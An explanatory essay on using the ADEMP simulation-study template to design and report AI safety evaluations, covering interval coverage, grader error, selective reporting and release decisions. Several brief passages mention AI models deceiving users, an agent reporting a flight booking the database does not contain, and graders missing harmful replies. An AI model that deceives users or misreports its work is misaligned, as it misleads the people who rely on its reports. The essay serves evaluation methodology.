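# ADEMP as a Template for Reporting AI Safety Evaluations

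## What is a simulation study, and what are the five elements of ADEMP?

ADEMP is a structure for planning and reporting simulation studies, which are computer experiments that test statistical methods on artificial data generated from a known source. The name stands for its five elements: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. Morris, White and Crowther (2017) introduced it in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, a tutorial for biostatisticians published in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2019. Researchers in other fields, including psychology, have since adopted it.

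People who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour do something similar. They build or collect test cases, run a system on them, and summarise the results in a number that others rely on. Whether ADEMP can work as a template for reporting these tests depends on how closely they resemble simulation studies.

### Why statisticians test methods on artificial data

A statistical method turns data into a conclusion, such as an estimate of how well a drug works, with a range of plausible values. With real data, nobody can check that conclusion directly. If a trial of 500 patients yields an estimate that a drug cuts deaths by 30%, the true figure might be 20% or 40%. In a simulation study, the researcher chooses the truth beforehand. For example, she sets the drug's true effect at a 25% reduction in deaths, writes a program that generates records for 500 imaginary patients with that effect, and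 applies the method to those records without using the true value. The difference between the estimate and 25% is the method's error on that dataset. Because luck alone could make a single estimate good or bad, the program repeats the process with new random numbers, often a thousand times or more, and the collected errors show how the method behaves.

Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, liken a simulation study to a controlled experiment, and testing methods on a real dataset to a case study. Researchers can also study methods with algebra. When it works, an algebraic result can cover many situations at once, but it may hold only for data from one specific model. Morris and colleagues explain that simulation is most useful when a method rests on wrong assumptions or the data are messy, since the researcher can build the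 problem into the data and measure its effect. Statisticians also simulate to check their algebra and code, to see whether an approximation meant for large samples holds in small ones, and to choose a sample size for a planned study.

A simulation study gives results only for the situations that someone chose to simulate. Morris and colleagues quote the statistician Patrick Royston, who said that such studies "reveal points of light on a landscape" but do not illuminate all of it.

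### The five elements

The aims state which property of a method the study will examine. A researcher may want to know whether a method is right on average, how much its estimates vary, whether its confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should, or how well it holds up when its assumptions fail. Some studies are designed to show that a method works in at least one setting, and others to make it fail. This choice affects the rest of the design, since wildly unrealistic data can help show where a method fails but are much less useful for recommending it for everyday work. The *ADEMP-PreReg Template for Simulation Studies* (2024), a form that turns the five elements into questions for researchers to answer before they start, warns against aims as vague as investigating "the performance of method X under different circumstances".

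The data-generating mechanism is the full procedure, including any random steps, that produces each artificial dataset. Researchers usually spend more time planning it than any other element. Morris and colleagues prefer "mechanism" to "model" because "model" implies a parametric model, meaning a mathematical distribution with a few adjustable numbers (parameters), such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread. In a parametric simulation, the researcher chooses the distribution and its parameters, so she knows the truth exactly and can try values that nobody has seen in practice. Data can also come from resampling, in which the program draws records at random, with replacement, from a real dataset. Nobody knows the process that originally produced those records, so a resampling study has a mechanism but no known model.

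Resampling has the advantage of being relevant to at least one real case, though it typically explores only that one. It also treats the dataset as if it were an entire population, which can mislead researchers. Suppose a trial found a small difference between drug and placebo that could easily be due to chance. In the population implied by resampling, that difference is real, so a researcher who treats the resamples as data on an ineffective drug will misjudge every method she tests.

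Most studies use more than one mechanism, because a method that does well with 1,000 patients may fail with 30. The features that vary between mechanisms are called factors, and they usually include sample size and the true value of the quantity of interest. In a fully factorial design, the researcher runs every combination of factor levels. Siepe and colleagues, for example, compared three ways of analysing before-and-after measurements under three sizes of treatment effect and three strengths of correlation between the two measurements, for a total of nine combinations. Such a design reveals interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two factors with eight and five levels need 40 combinations, whereas varying them one at a time from a base case needs only 12. When researchers vary factors one at a time, Morris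 and colleagues suggest using the results to predict performance at an untried combination, such as the highest level of both factors, then running that combination to see whether the prediction holds.

An estimand is the quantity that a study sets out to estimate, defined independently of how anyone estimates it. It is often a parameter of the data-generating model, but it can be harder to identify. Suppose two analyses of a randomised drug trial estimate the drug's effect on the odds of recovery, and only one adjusts for the patients' age. The adjusted analysis estimates the effect among patients of the same age, while the unadjusted analysis estimates the effect in the whole population. These effects have different values when measured with odds, so the analyses' average answers differ even over thousands of simulated trials, although each can be unbiased for its own estimand.

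Not every simulation study has an estimand, so Morris and colleagues use the broader term "target". In a study of hypothesis tests, the target is the null hypothesis, and the researcher measures how often a test rejects it when it is true (the type I error rate) and when it is false (power). The target is the true model for methods that choose between models, the predictions for prediction methods, and the chosen design for methods of planning a study. A method may do well against one target and badly against another. For example, the best procedure for estimating the effect of smoking on heart disease may not be the best for predicting who will fall ill.

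Methods are the procedures under test, which can be formulas, software, study designs, or whole sequences of decisions. For example, some statistical models occasionally fail to produce an answer, and in practice an analyst then tries another model. A researcher can test the first model alone and count its failures, or treat the whole routine of trying one model and switching if it fails as a single method. A study that aims to find the best method has to include the serious contenders, and it may also need to include a method with known flaws if many people still use it.

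Performance measures are numbers that describe how well a method works. Bias is the average estimate minus the true value. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which a method's confidence interval contains the true value, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%. The empirical standard error is the spread of the estimates across repetitions. Any one of these measures can mislead on its own, as Morris and colleagues showed with simulated survival data on 500 patients. One method wrongly assumed that the risk of death stays constant over time. Its estimates of the treatment effect were about 10% too close to zero, yet its 95% intervals had a coverage of 96%. The method also overstated its uncertainty by about 11%, which widened the intervals enough to make up for the bias.

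### A small study from start to finish

An example with two simple formulas shows the elements working together. The aim is to compare two 95% confidence intervals for a failure rate when failures are rare and trials are few. The data-generating mechanism is 20 independent trials, each with a 5% chance of failure. The estimand is the failure rate, whose true value is 5%. Coverage is the performance measure. The methods are the Wald interval, which is the standard textbook formula, and the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Write X for the number of failures, n for the number of trials, p̂ for the observed rate X/n, and z for 1.96, the value from the normal distribution that corresponds to 95% confidence. Then the intervals are:

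Wald: p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

Wilson: (X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± ( z√n / (n + z²) ) √( p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n) )

The Wald and Wilson intervals both use the normal approximation, but they compute the standard error differently. The Wald interval computes it from the observed rate. The Wilson interval consists of every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from the candidate rate.

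Twenty trials have only 21 possible outcomes, so adding probabilities gives the exact coverage, and a simulation would serve as a check. The table lists each outcome's probability when the true rate is 5%.

| Failures in 20 trials | Probability | Wald interval | Contains 5%? | Wilson interval | Contains 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 0% to 0% | no | 0% to 16.1% | yes |
| 1 | 37.7% | −4.6% to 14.6% | yes | 0.9% to 23.6% | yes |
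| 2 | 18.9% | −3.1% to 23.1% | yes | 2.8% to 30.1% | yes |
| 3 | 6.0% | −0.6% to 30.6% | yes | 5.2% to 36.0% | no |
| 4 | 1.3% | 2.5% to 37.5% | yes | 8.1% to 41.6% | no |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | starts at 6.0% or higher | no | starts at 11.2% or higher | no |

The Wald interval contains the true rate when there are one to four failures, which gives a coverage of 63.9%. The Wilson interval contains it when there are two failures or fewer, for a coverage of 92.5%. Almost all of the Wald interval's shortfall comes from the top row, where there are no failures. There p̂ is zero, so p̂(1 − p̂) is zero too, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as if failures were impossible. This outcome has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 35.8%. If its interval were wide enough to include 5%, the coverage would be 99.7%. More trials help only slowly. The chance of seeing no failures stays above 5% until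 n reaches 59, so at this failure rate the Wald interval can't reach 95% coverage with a smaller sample.

Measuring only bias would not have revealed any of this. Both intervals are calculated from the same observed rate p̂, which equals 5% on average and so has zero bias.

Where no exact calculation is available, the researcher generates n_sim datasets, computes both intervals for each and counts how often they contain 5%. Her result is an estimate and carries an error of its own. The Monte Carlo standard error measures how much the result would vary if she ran the whole study again with different random numbers. For an estimated coverage c it is

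√( c(1 − c) / n_sim )

and solving for n_sim gives the number of repetitions needed for a chosen precision. If she expects a coverage of 95% and wants a standard error of half a percentage point, she needs 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.005² = 1,900 repetitions. The worst case is a coverage of 50%, which takes 10,000. With 1,900 repetitions the standard error would be about 1.1 points for the Wald interval and 0.6 for the Wilson interval. That is ample for telling 64% from 92%, and enough to show that the Wilson interval also falls short of 95%. The 1,900 repetitions are separate from the 20 trials inside each dataset. Adding repetitions sharpens the picture of how a method performs with 20 trials, and does nothing to improve the method.

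The ranking of the two methods holds for one mechanism only. At a true rate of 50% and the same 20 trials, both intervals have a coverage of 95.9%, so a researcher who tried only that rate would call them equal. At a true rate of 0.88%, coverage drops to 16% for the Wald interval and 84% for the Wilson interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic. With a true rate of 0.5%, it climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and falls to 79.2% at 592. The extra trial pushes the upper limit for a single observed failure just below 0.5%, so the interval no longer contains the true rate when there is one failure, which has a probability of about 15%. A study with one sample size and one true rate could have found either the high coverage or the low one. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the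 Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one.

The example is close to current practice in AI testing. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that several recent works on evaluating language models recommend or use the Wald formula. On a real set of 20 tool-use questions, they found that some Wald intervals collapsed to zero width and others ran past 0% or 100%. They then ran a simulation study, with true accuracies drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, and found that nominal 95% intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. That figure averages over all the accuracies, which Morris and colleagues advise against, and it hides the worst cases. With 100 questions and a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures, which produces a zero-width interval that misses the true rate, so coverage cannot exceed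 63%.

### What a safety evaluation consists of

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something dangerous or unwanted. An evaluator might test whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its user when deception would help it finish a job. Many safety evaluations are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed procedure for running and scoring AI systems on them. Others are less standardised, such as red-teaming, in which people or programs probe a system for weaknesses as an attacker would.

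Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. A task may be one question. For an agent, a system that acts over many steps by using tools, the task also needs an environment, which consists of the files, programs, databases or websites the agent works on, usually inside a sandbox that isolates them from the outside world. The environment also matters for scoring, because an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

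A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control software that lets it act as an agent. It passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results and controls when the run ends. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model may score higher or lower in another scaffold. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists scaffold design and sandbox configuration among the extra considerations that distinguish agent tests from simpler benchmarks.

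The grader is the program, person or language model that turns a run into a score. Programs are fast and consistent but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Language models can grade open-ended answers, but their scores vary and need checking against human judgement. Human experts are slow and expensive. All of them can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. In another benchmark, the tests checked for a script at a file path the task description never mentioned. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. In a safety evaluation, such a fault could make a model seem to lack a dangerous ability that it has.

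Evaluators run each task several times because a model's behaviour varies between runs. They can report the average success rate, the chance of at least one success in k runs, or the chance that all k runs succeed. These measures diverge quickly as k grows. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. When a harmful behaviour is rare, the number of runs determines how likely an evaluator is to observe it. A model that misbehaves in 5% of runs has more than a one-in-three chance of showing no misbehaviour in 20 independent runs. Even when none is observed in those 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the misbehaviour rate extends to 16%.

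## What problems in simulation studies was ADEMP meant to fix, and has it?

Statisticians expect medical researchers to report the uncertainty in their results, but have often left it out when reporting their own simulations. Complaints about this go back to 1975. When Morris and colleagues surveyed recent papers for their tutorial, they found the same fault and several others, and offered ADEMP as a remedy. Two reviews of published simulation studies, one from before ADEMP and one from after, can't show whether it has worked. No reporting structure alone can stop researchers from choosing conditions that favour their own method.

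### What two reviews found

Of the 264 research articles in the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, 199 included at least one simulation study. Morris and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 100 of these. They chose that sample size so that the standard error of any percentage they reported would be at most five percentage points.

The articles were weakest at reporting how precise their results were. Ninety-three did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors. Of the 87 that gave the number of repetitions, four gave a reason for it, and one of those was mainly to limit computing time. Common choices were 500 and 1,000. With 500 repetitions, an estimated coverage of 95% has a Monte Carlo standard error of about one point. If two methods each have a true coverage of 95% and a researcher tests each on its own 500 datasets, their estimates will differ by two points or more about one time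 in seven by chance alone. A reader who sees only "94%" and "96%" may think the second method is better.

Of the 64 studies that set out to estimate some quantity, 13 did not specify which. Eight articles had at least one unclear performance measure. Morris and colleagues give the example of "mean error", a name for bias, being used to label the formula for mean absolute error. Errors of +10 and −10 give a bias of zero but a mean absolute error of 10.

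Convergence, meaning how often a method produced an answer, was relevant in 85 studies, but only 12 of them reported it. Leaving it out can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose 200 of 1,000 simulated datasets are hard, and a method's intervals contain the true value for 95% of the easy datasets and 70% of the hard ones. Its overall coverage is 90%. A second method that does equally well on the easy datasets but crashes on every hard one will show 95% coverage, unless the researcher counts the crashes.

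Siepe and colleagues, including Morris, did a similar review in psychology. They read 321 articles from the 2021 and 2022 issues of three methods journals to find 100 with a simulation study. The table compares the two reviews.

| | Morris and colleagues: biostatistics, 2015 | Siepe and colleagues: psychology, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| No measure of Monte Carlo uncertainty | 93% | 77% |
| Gave a reason for the number of repetitions | 4 of 87 (5%) | 8% |
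| Reported convergence | 12 of 85 (14%) | 19% |
| Estimand missing or unclear | 13 of 64 (20%) | 20% |
| Gave the parameters that generated the data | 91 of 97 (94%) | 95% |
| Did not name the software | 38% | 9% |

Siepe and colleagues also could not get the code for 64% of the studies. Some authors had promised it on request, and others had linked to pages that no longer worked. Most articles (94%) stated an aim, though often a vague one.

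Errors in simulation studies can spread widely. One study led to the rule that a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, needs ten events (such as deaths) per variable. Researchers have cited the rule more than 8,000 times, but a later team could not replicate the study behind it. Siepe and colleagues also cite the later team's work as evidence that failed runs can change a study's conclusions.

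The table can't show that ADEMP improved simulation studies, even though most rows look slightly better for psychology and Morris and colleagues introduced ADEMP between the two periods. The two reviews covered different fields and used different criteria. For example, Siepe and colleagues accepted a box plot as a measure of uncertainty, while Morris and colleagues looked for standard errors. The psychology review also didn't compare articles that followed ADEMP with articles that did not. A fair test would apply one set of criteria to the same journals before and after ADEMP appeared, preferably alongside journals whose authors rarely use it. Siepe and colleagues report that ADEMP is now widely used in biostatistics, but wide use doesn't show that studies have improved.

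The table also suggests why the five headings might help less than hoped. Even in 2015, most researchers reported the items that ADEMP's headings cover directly, such as the parameters of the data-generating mechanism and the estimand. They mostly left out the precision of the results, the reason for the number of repetitions and the count of failed runs, none of which has its own heading. Morris and colleagues discuss all three at length in their tutorial, but a researcher who only fills in the five headings may miss them.

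### An invented method that beat its rivals

A report can describe a study in full and still mislead if the researcher tried other designs first and kept the most flattering one. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) demonstrated this in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*. They invented a prediction method that they had no reason to think was an improvement, tested it honestly, and then made it look superior.

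Their method, AINET, is a variant of the elastic net, a form of regression that guards against fitting noise by penalising large coefficients. AINET adjusts the penalty for each variable according to its importance as estimated by a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees. When the outcome depends on the variables in a simple linear way, this adjustment should add nothing to the ordinary elastic net, even though the idea sounds sensible.

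Pawel and colleagues first wrote and publicly registered a protocol that followed ADEMP. They planned to compare how well AINET and four other methods predicted a yes-or-no outcome under conditions typical of medical prediction models. The other methods were logistic regression, the elastic net, a random forest and the adaptive elastic net, which also varies its penalties between variables. The protocol covered 128 combinations of sample size, number of events per variable, frequency of the outcome and correlation between variables. The main performance measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. They calculated from a small pilot run that 2,000 repetitions would reduce the Monte Carlo standard error to 0.0001.

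When the study was run as planned, AINET performed virtually the same as the elastic net. Logistic regression did better than AINET in most conditions, which is unsurprising because the data were simulated from a logistic model. AINET did better than logistic regression mainly when samples were small and there were few events per variable.

Pawel and colleagues then made three changes that a paper need not disclose. First, they altered the data-generating mechanism so that only a few variables affected the outcome and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat its competitors in some conditions and was no worse in others, but it improved on the elastic net only slightly or not at all. So they removed the elastic net from the comparison. A researcher could defend this by saying that the three remaining competitors covered a range from less to more flexible methods. Finally, because AINET still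 showed no advantage in some conditions, they reported only the conditions with few events per variable. The excuse could be that journals want short papers, or that AINET had been meant for such data all along.

Only the first change affected how well AINET predicted relative to its competitors, and it barely helped against the elastic net, the most important of them. The other two changes made AINET look generally superior by hiding unfavourable results. Every number in the final version would be correct. The paper could have a section for each element of ADEMP and report Monte Carlo standard errors, and a reader still could not discover the original mechanism. A peer reviewer might ask why the elastic net was missing, but could not know that the authors had tested it and dropped it.

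The experiment shows that such manipulation is easy, but not how common it is. Pawel and colleagues believe that researchers rarely do it on purpose. They think honest researchers end up making the same choices because they expect their method to do well, can find a reasonable justification for each step, and are more likely to get published if their method outperforms the others.

### Preregistration when data are cheap

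Pawel and colleagues' preferred remedy is to register a protocol before the study starts, so that readers can compare the plan with the result. Siepe and colleagues wrote the ADEMP-PreReg template to make this easier. It explains each question and gives example answers. Researchers can upload the completed form to a public archive that records the date, then turn it into the paper's methods section. They can also commit in advance to a rule for calling one method better than another. For example, method X might count as better than method Y only if X's estimated performance minus its Monte Carlo standard error exceeds Y's estimated performance plus its Monte Carlo standard error.

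A registered plan can be revised. Siepe and colleagues filled in the template for their own comparison of three ways to analyse before-and-after measurements, then realised that the planned number of repetitions might be too small to estimate power precisely enough. They raised it to 10,000 and disclosed the change.

Regulators have begun to commission work of this kind. The European Medicines Agency paid for a simulation study of ways to estimate a drug's effect when events during a trial disturb the comparison, as when cancer patients in the control group switch to the new drug. In March, Ristl, Jespersen and colleagues (2026) set out four types of trial in *Simulation study protocol*. For each, they specified how to generate the data, what to estimate and which methods to compare, and they planned 10,000 runs per scenario where computing time allowed. The protocol is in a public catalogue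 run by European medicines regulators.

The results were published in June in the *Simulation study report* by Ristl, Jespersen and colleagues (2026), which lists departures from the protocol with a reason for each. In the cancer scenarios, the planned recruitment rate left too many simulated trials short of the required number of deaths, so the researchers raised it by half. They also corrected one scenario in which the planned values would have given the two groups different average health at the start, which randomisation should prevent. They added two scenarios with heavy dropout and labelled them as additions, so a reader who distrusts them can disregard them. A reader of a polished AINET paper could not have done this. However, the agency's study is a single research contract and does not oblige drug companies to register their own simulations.

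Preregistration is also a weaker safeguard for simulations than for clinical trials. A trial's data do not exist when researchers register it and can take years to collect, whereas a simulation may take an afternoon. Pawel and colleagues concede that a researcher can try one design after another until the favoured method wins, and only then write and register a protocol. Siepe and colleagues add that it is hard to verify that a registration came before the work. The same would be true of any AI evaluation that is quick to rerun. Pawel and colleagues say it is unknown whether protocols prevent questionable practices in simulation studies, but they still recommend protocols for making at least some of the process visible.

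Simulated data are easy to generate, so anyone with the code can repeat a study with new random numbers. This is a good check for luck, because a result that depended on too few repetitions or a lucky starting seed will probably disappear. It is a poor check for a biased design. AINET would beat logistic regression again, because its advantage came from the data-generating mechanism, which would also produce the new data.

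Other safeguards apply to the design or the analysis itself. Analysts can work without knowing which method is which until the analysis is fixed, or one group can generate the data while another analyses them. Researchers who favour rival methods can design the study together. Siepe and colleagues also suggest that a shared computer could record when each simulation ran, though they say the idea needs more work. They would not make preregistration compulsory for early, exploratory studies, where it could slow research down.

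### Letting other people choose the data

A more radical proposal is to stop researchers from designing the tests for their own methods. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026) suggests that each field collect its existing data-generating mechanisms, methods and performance measures into one shared benchmark. Someone with a new method would run it on the existing mechanisms and add the results. Someone with a new mechanism would contribute it separately and run the existing methods on it. Results would then accumulate, whereas at present each paper tends to compare a few methods on data designed for that paper.

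Their prototype covers methods for correcting publication bias, the distortion caused when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. The main simulation studies of these methods have been cited over 26,000 times in total, but they overlap so little that readers can't easily compare their results. Bartoš and colleagues took the mechanisms from four earlier studies and ran every method on all of them. One recent method, a revision of p-uniform, did consistently well on two of the four sets, so a study that used only those two would have made it look dependable. It behaved erratically on the other two, apparently because some of the simulated literatures contained few or no statistically non-significant results.

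The prototype also shows how hard it is to remove every conflict of interest. Bartoš helped develop RoBMA, one of the methods in the benchmark, and discloses this, noting that other researchers designed all the data-generating mechanisms. But Bartoš and colleagues added some of the performance measures themselves. One of these compares how often a method reports an effect when there is one with how often it does so when there is none, and only RoBMA scored well on it. The measure is reasonable, since a test that reports effects everywhere is of little use, but the choice of measures can favour a method just as the choice of data can.

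Bartoš and colleagues took the idea from machine learning, where researchers have long compared systems on shared test sets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Statisticians are therefore borrowing from AI benchmarks, while their own reporting structure might be useful to the people who build those benchmarks. The borrowed approach has the same problems as AI benchmarks. Developers can tune a method to raise its overall score, and the score depends on how the benchmark weights its parts.

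Suppose a benchmark has four sets of mechanisms with 100 conditions each, and someone contributes a fifth set with 600. If the ranking averages over conditions, the fifth set determines 60% of the score. Averaging over sets cuts its share to 20%, but the contributor can restore it to 60% by submitting the same conditions as six sets of 100. Bartoš and colleagues discuss both kinds of distortion and offer no rule that avoids them. They advise against treating the top-ranked method as the best for every application, and see more value in using a benchmark to rule out clearly poor methods and learn which conditions suit the rest.

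## What corresponds to each ADEMP element in a safety evaluation?

ADEMP describes studies that test statistical methods, and two parts of a safety evaluation could correspond to the method. One is the AI system, which receives tasks and responds to them, much as a statistical method receives data and returns an estimate. The other is the evaluation itself, which takes in a system's behaviour and returns a number meant to describe the system. The choice between them changes what every other ADEMP element corresponds to, and therefore which question the report answers.

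An invented test illustrates both. An evaluator writes 1,000 requests for help with fraud and sends each one once to two assistants, A and B. A language model grades the replies and marks 20 of A's and 50 of B's as helping with the fraud, so the harm rates are 2% and 5%. The company that built A will release it if its harm rate is below 3%.

### The AI system as the method

| ADEMP element | Counterpart | In the fraud test |
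|---|---|---|
| Aims | Compare systems, or check one against a standard | Find out which assistant helps with fraud less often |
| Data-generating mechanism | The process that produces the tasks | The way the evaluator wrote the 1,000 requests |
| Estimand or other target | The right behaviour on each task | A reply that gives no help with the fraud |
| Methods | The AI systems | Assistants A and B |
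| Performance measures | Success rate or harm rate | 2% for A and 5% for B |

The estimand fits safety evaluations least well, because an assistant that refuses a request isn't estimating anything. The broader term "target" works better, and for an assistant it means the right response.

The word "method" is as ambiguous in safety evaluations as in statistics. Bartoš and colleagues point out that it can mean a general procedure, a program that carries it out, or that program with particular settings. "Assistant A" could likewise mean a model, the model in a particular scaffold, or the model and scaffold with particular instructions, so evaluators have to report which they mean.

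Research on optimisation algorithms, which search for the best settings of something, offers a precedent for this use of ADEMP. Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2024), in *Utility-based optimization of Fujikawa's basket trial design*, planned to compare eight algorithms for tuning a clinical trial. They noted that ADEMP was meant for statistical methods and adapted it by replacing the data-generating mechanism with two test problems. Nobody knew the true best settings, so they planned to count how often each algorithm did at least as well as a plain search through 1,000 combinations. Evaluators who compare an AI agent with human experts are in a similar position. They can learn whether the agent beats the experts, but not how far it falls short of the best possible result.

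A test of a single system needs a standard like this. Siepe and colleagues warn that a study of a single method can be ambiguous if nothing defines good performance. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but a harm rate of 2% has no built-in standard, so someone has to supply one, such as the company's 3% limit or a rival assistant's score.

### The evaluation as the method

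| ADEMP element | Counterpart | In the fraud test |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Find out how far the evaluation's result can be from the truth | Find out how often the test would pass an assistant that is over the limit |
| Data-generating mechanism | The AI system and its use, with the randomness in both | Assistant A and the people who ask it for help with fraud |
| Estimand | A property of the system | The share of such requests with which A would help |
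| Methods | The evaluation procedure, from the choice of tasks to the final calculation | The 1,000 requests, the grader and the formula for the interval |
| Performance measures | The procedure's own bias, coverage and error rates | How far and how often the test is wrong about A |

Treating the evaluation as the method, instead of the system, changes the 2% from a performance measure that summarizes 1,000 repetitions to a single estimate from one repetition of the whole test. Nobody knows the error of that estimate. The requests also become part of the method instead of the data.

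*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) treats the AI system as a source of data in this way. It describes repeated runs of a model on one task, under fixed conditions, as a Monte Carlo simulation, and uses the spread of the responses to characterise the model. Measuring the bias of an evaluation also requires a known true value to compare its results with.

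*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) obtains one by simulating the answers and the grader. The simulated grader recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the average score is therefore

0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

A model that gets everything wrong scores 30%, one that gets everything right scores 90%, and the score is correct on average only when the true accuracy, θ, is 75%. In 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true accuracies, the usual confidence interval almost never contained the true value, except at a few of those accuracies. In a safety evaluation, a grader that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless replies would give a 30% harm rate to a system whose replies were all harmless.

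### Two questions about one result

The table with the system as the method is for judging which system is safer on these tasks. In the fraud test, system A is safer if the grades are right. The gap of three percentage points is 3.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The other table covers how wrong this test could be about this system, which can't be determined from the 1,000 graded replies alone. The evaluator has to assume what the truth is and work out what the test would report. Suppose A's true rate of helping with such requests is 4%, and the grader misses half of all harmful replies but never flags a harmless one. Then the test reports 2% on average, a bias of minus two percentage points. Its 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 5% of the time, and A passes the 3% limit in about 98% of repetitions.

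The same faulty grader doesn't change the ranking, since B's true rate would be 10% and A would still be safer. That holds only because the grader misses the same share of harmful replies from both assistants. If it missed none of B's harmful replies but 80% of A's, perhaps because A words them more subtly, the true rates would be 10% for A and 5% for B.

A test can also be good for a release decision but poor for a ranking. Suppose the grader is perfect and two assistants have true harm rates of 2.0% and 2.1%. The worse assistant would get the better score in about four reruns out of ten, but each assistant would correctly pass the 3% limit in more than 95% of reruns.

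Leaderboards rank systems on a shared set of tasks, so they suit the table in which the system is the method. A release decision usually concerns one system and the harm it might do outside the test. The company needs to know how often its test would pass a system that should be stopped, so here the evaluation is the method. Running the test more times will not necessarily answer that question. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove that if two possible states of the world produce the same observations but different values of the target, no estimator can converge on the right value in both. Two assistants that respond identically to the 1,000 test requests but differently to real fraudsters are such a pair, and repeating those requests would not tell them apart.

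A report that mixes the two questions is ambiguous even when all its numbers are correct. Suppose it gives A's harm rate as "2%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 3.1%". The interval might apply to rerunning the same requests or to requests the evaluator never wrote. The difference can be large. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues on coding tests that repeat each problem. The standard interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the problems in the test, and about half as wide as it should be for new problems.

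### Controlled experiment or case study?

Siepe and colleagues suggest that a simulation study is a controlled experiment and a test on real data is a case study. A safety benchmark has features of both. The evaluator writes or selects the tasks, runs every system under the same conditions and can repeat the test. She can also change one feature at a time, for example by sending each fraud request once with and once without a claim that the user works in a bank's security team. This is a controlled experiment because, with enough pairs, she can attribute a difference in harm rates to the claim.

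The evaluator doesn't know A's true harm rate, because nobody set it as they would in a simulation. Bartoš and colleagues explain that real data are good enough for comparing prediction methods, because researchers can check each prediction against what happened without knowing the process behind the data. Researchers generally can't assess bias or coverage this way. Similarly, an evaluator can rank A and B if she can grade each reply correctly, but she would need to know A's true harm rate to find out how wrong her test is about A.

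A benchmark is close to a controlled experiment when it compares systems on its own tasks, but it is a case study when someone uses it to judge how a system behaves elsewhere or how accurate the test is.

A simulation can be more or less realistic than a benchmark. Of the 97 studies in Morris and colleagues' review that generated data from a parametric model, 69 took none of their parameter values from real data. Such a study can be less realistic than a set of invented fraud requests. Its advantage is that the researcher can state exactly what she simulated, so others can judge how closely it matches the cases they care about.

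Some designs combine real data with a known truth. *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* (2025) discusses simulations that take their parameters from real datasets. Ye instead resampled language models' answers to mathematics problems, using 10,000 stored answers per problem. He treated the share of correct answers to each problem as the true success rate, then drew 32, 128 or 512 answers per problem. From these he computed confidence intervals for, roughly, the share of problems that a model can solve at least occasionally. Intervals from a common bootstrap method, which resamples the observed success rates, had coverage in the worst case of 0% with 32 answers per problem, 2% with 128 and 70% with 512. Ye's own intervals contained the true value every time.

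An evaluator with many stored replies to fraud requests could check her intervals in the same way. But she would be testing only the statistical calculation. She would be treating the stored grades as the truth, so she couldn't detect grading mistakes or requests that no fraudster would send.

### Three kinds of aim

Morris and colleagues describe simulation studies that offer a proof of concept, compare methods in realistic conditions or try to break a method. Safety evaluations have much the same range of aims, and the same result means different things under each.

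An evaluator may want a proof of concept, which shows that something can happen, for example that a model can write a working exploit or will lie to its user. One well-documented case is enough, and the setting can be highly artificial if the report describes it. The result doesn't show how common the behaviour is, and a failed attempt to produce it is only weak evidence that the model can't do it.

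Estimating how often something happens requires realistic tasks in realistic proportions, and enough runs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes human uplift studies as tests of whether people can carry out malicious tasks better with AI than without it. These studies also estimate a quantity, the difference between the two conditions, so they need a comparison group that works without AI.

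Red-teamers usually search for the worst case, as statisticians do when they try to break a method. A search yields the worst behaviour found so far, and the share of successful attempts depends on the searcher. Someone who finds a prompt that works and then tries 50 variations of it can raise that share even though the system hasn't changed. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know who searched, for how long, with what instructions and when they stopped.

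These aims can lead to apparently conflicting reports about the same system. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one out of every 10,000 conversations. An evaluator who samples 1,000 conversations at random has a 9.5% chance of seeing it. She will most likely report a rate of zero, with a Wilson interval that extends to 0.4%. A red-teamer who knows where to look might produce an example within an hour. Both would be right. With ten million conversations a day, the model would give dangerous help about 1,000 times.

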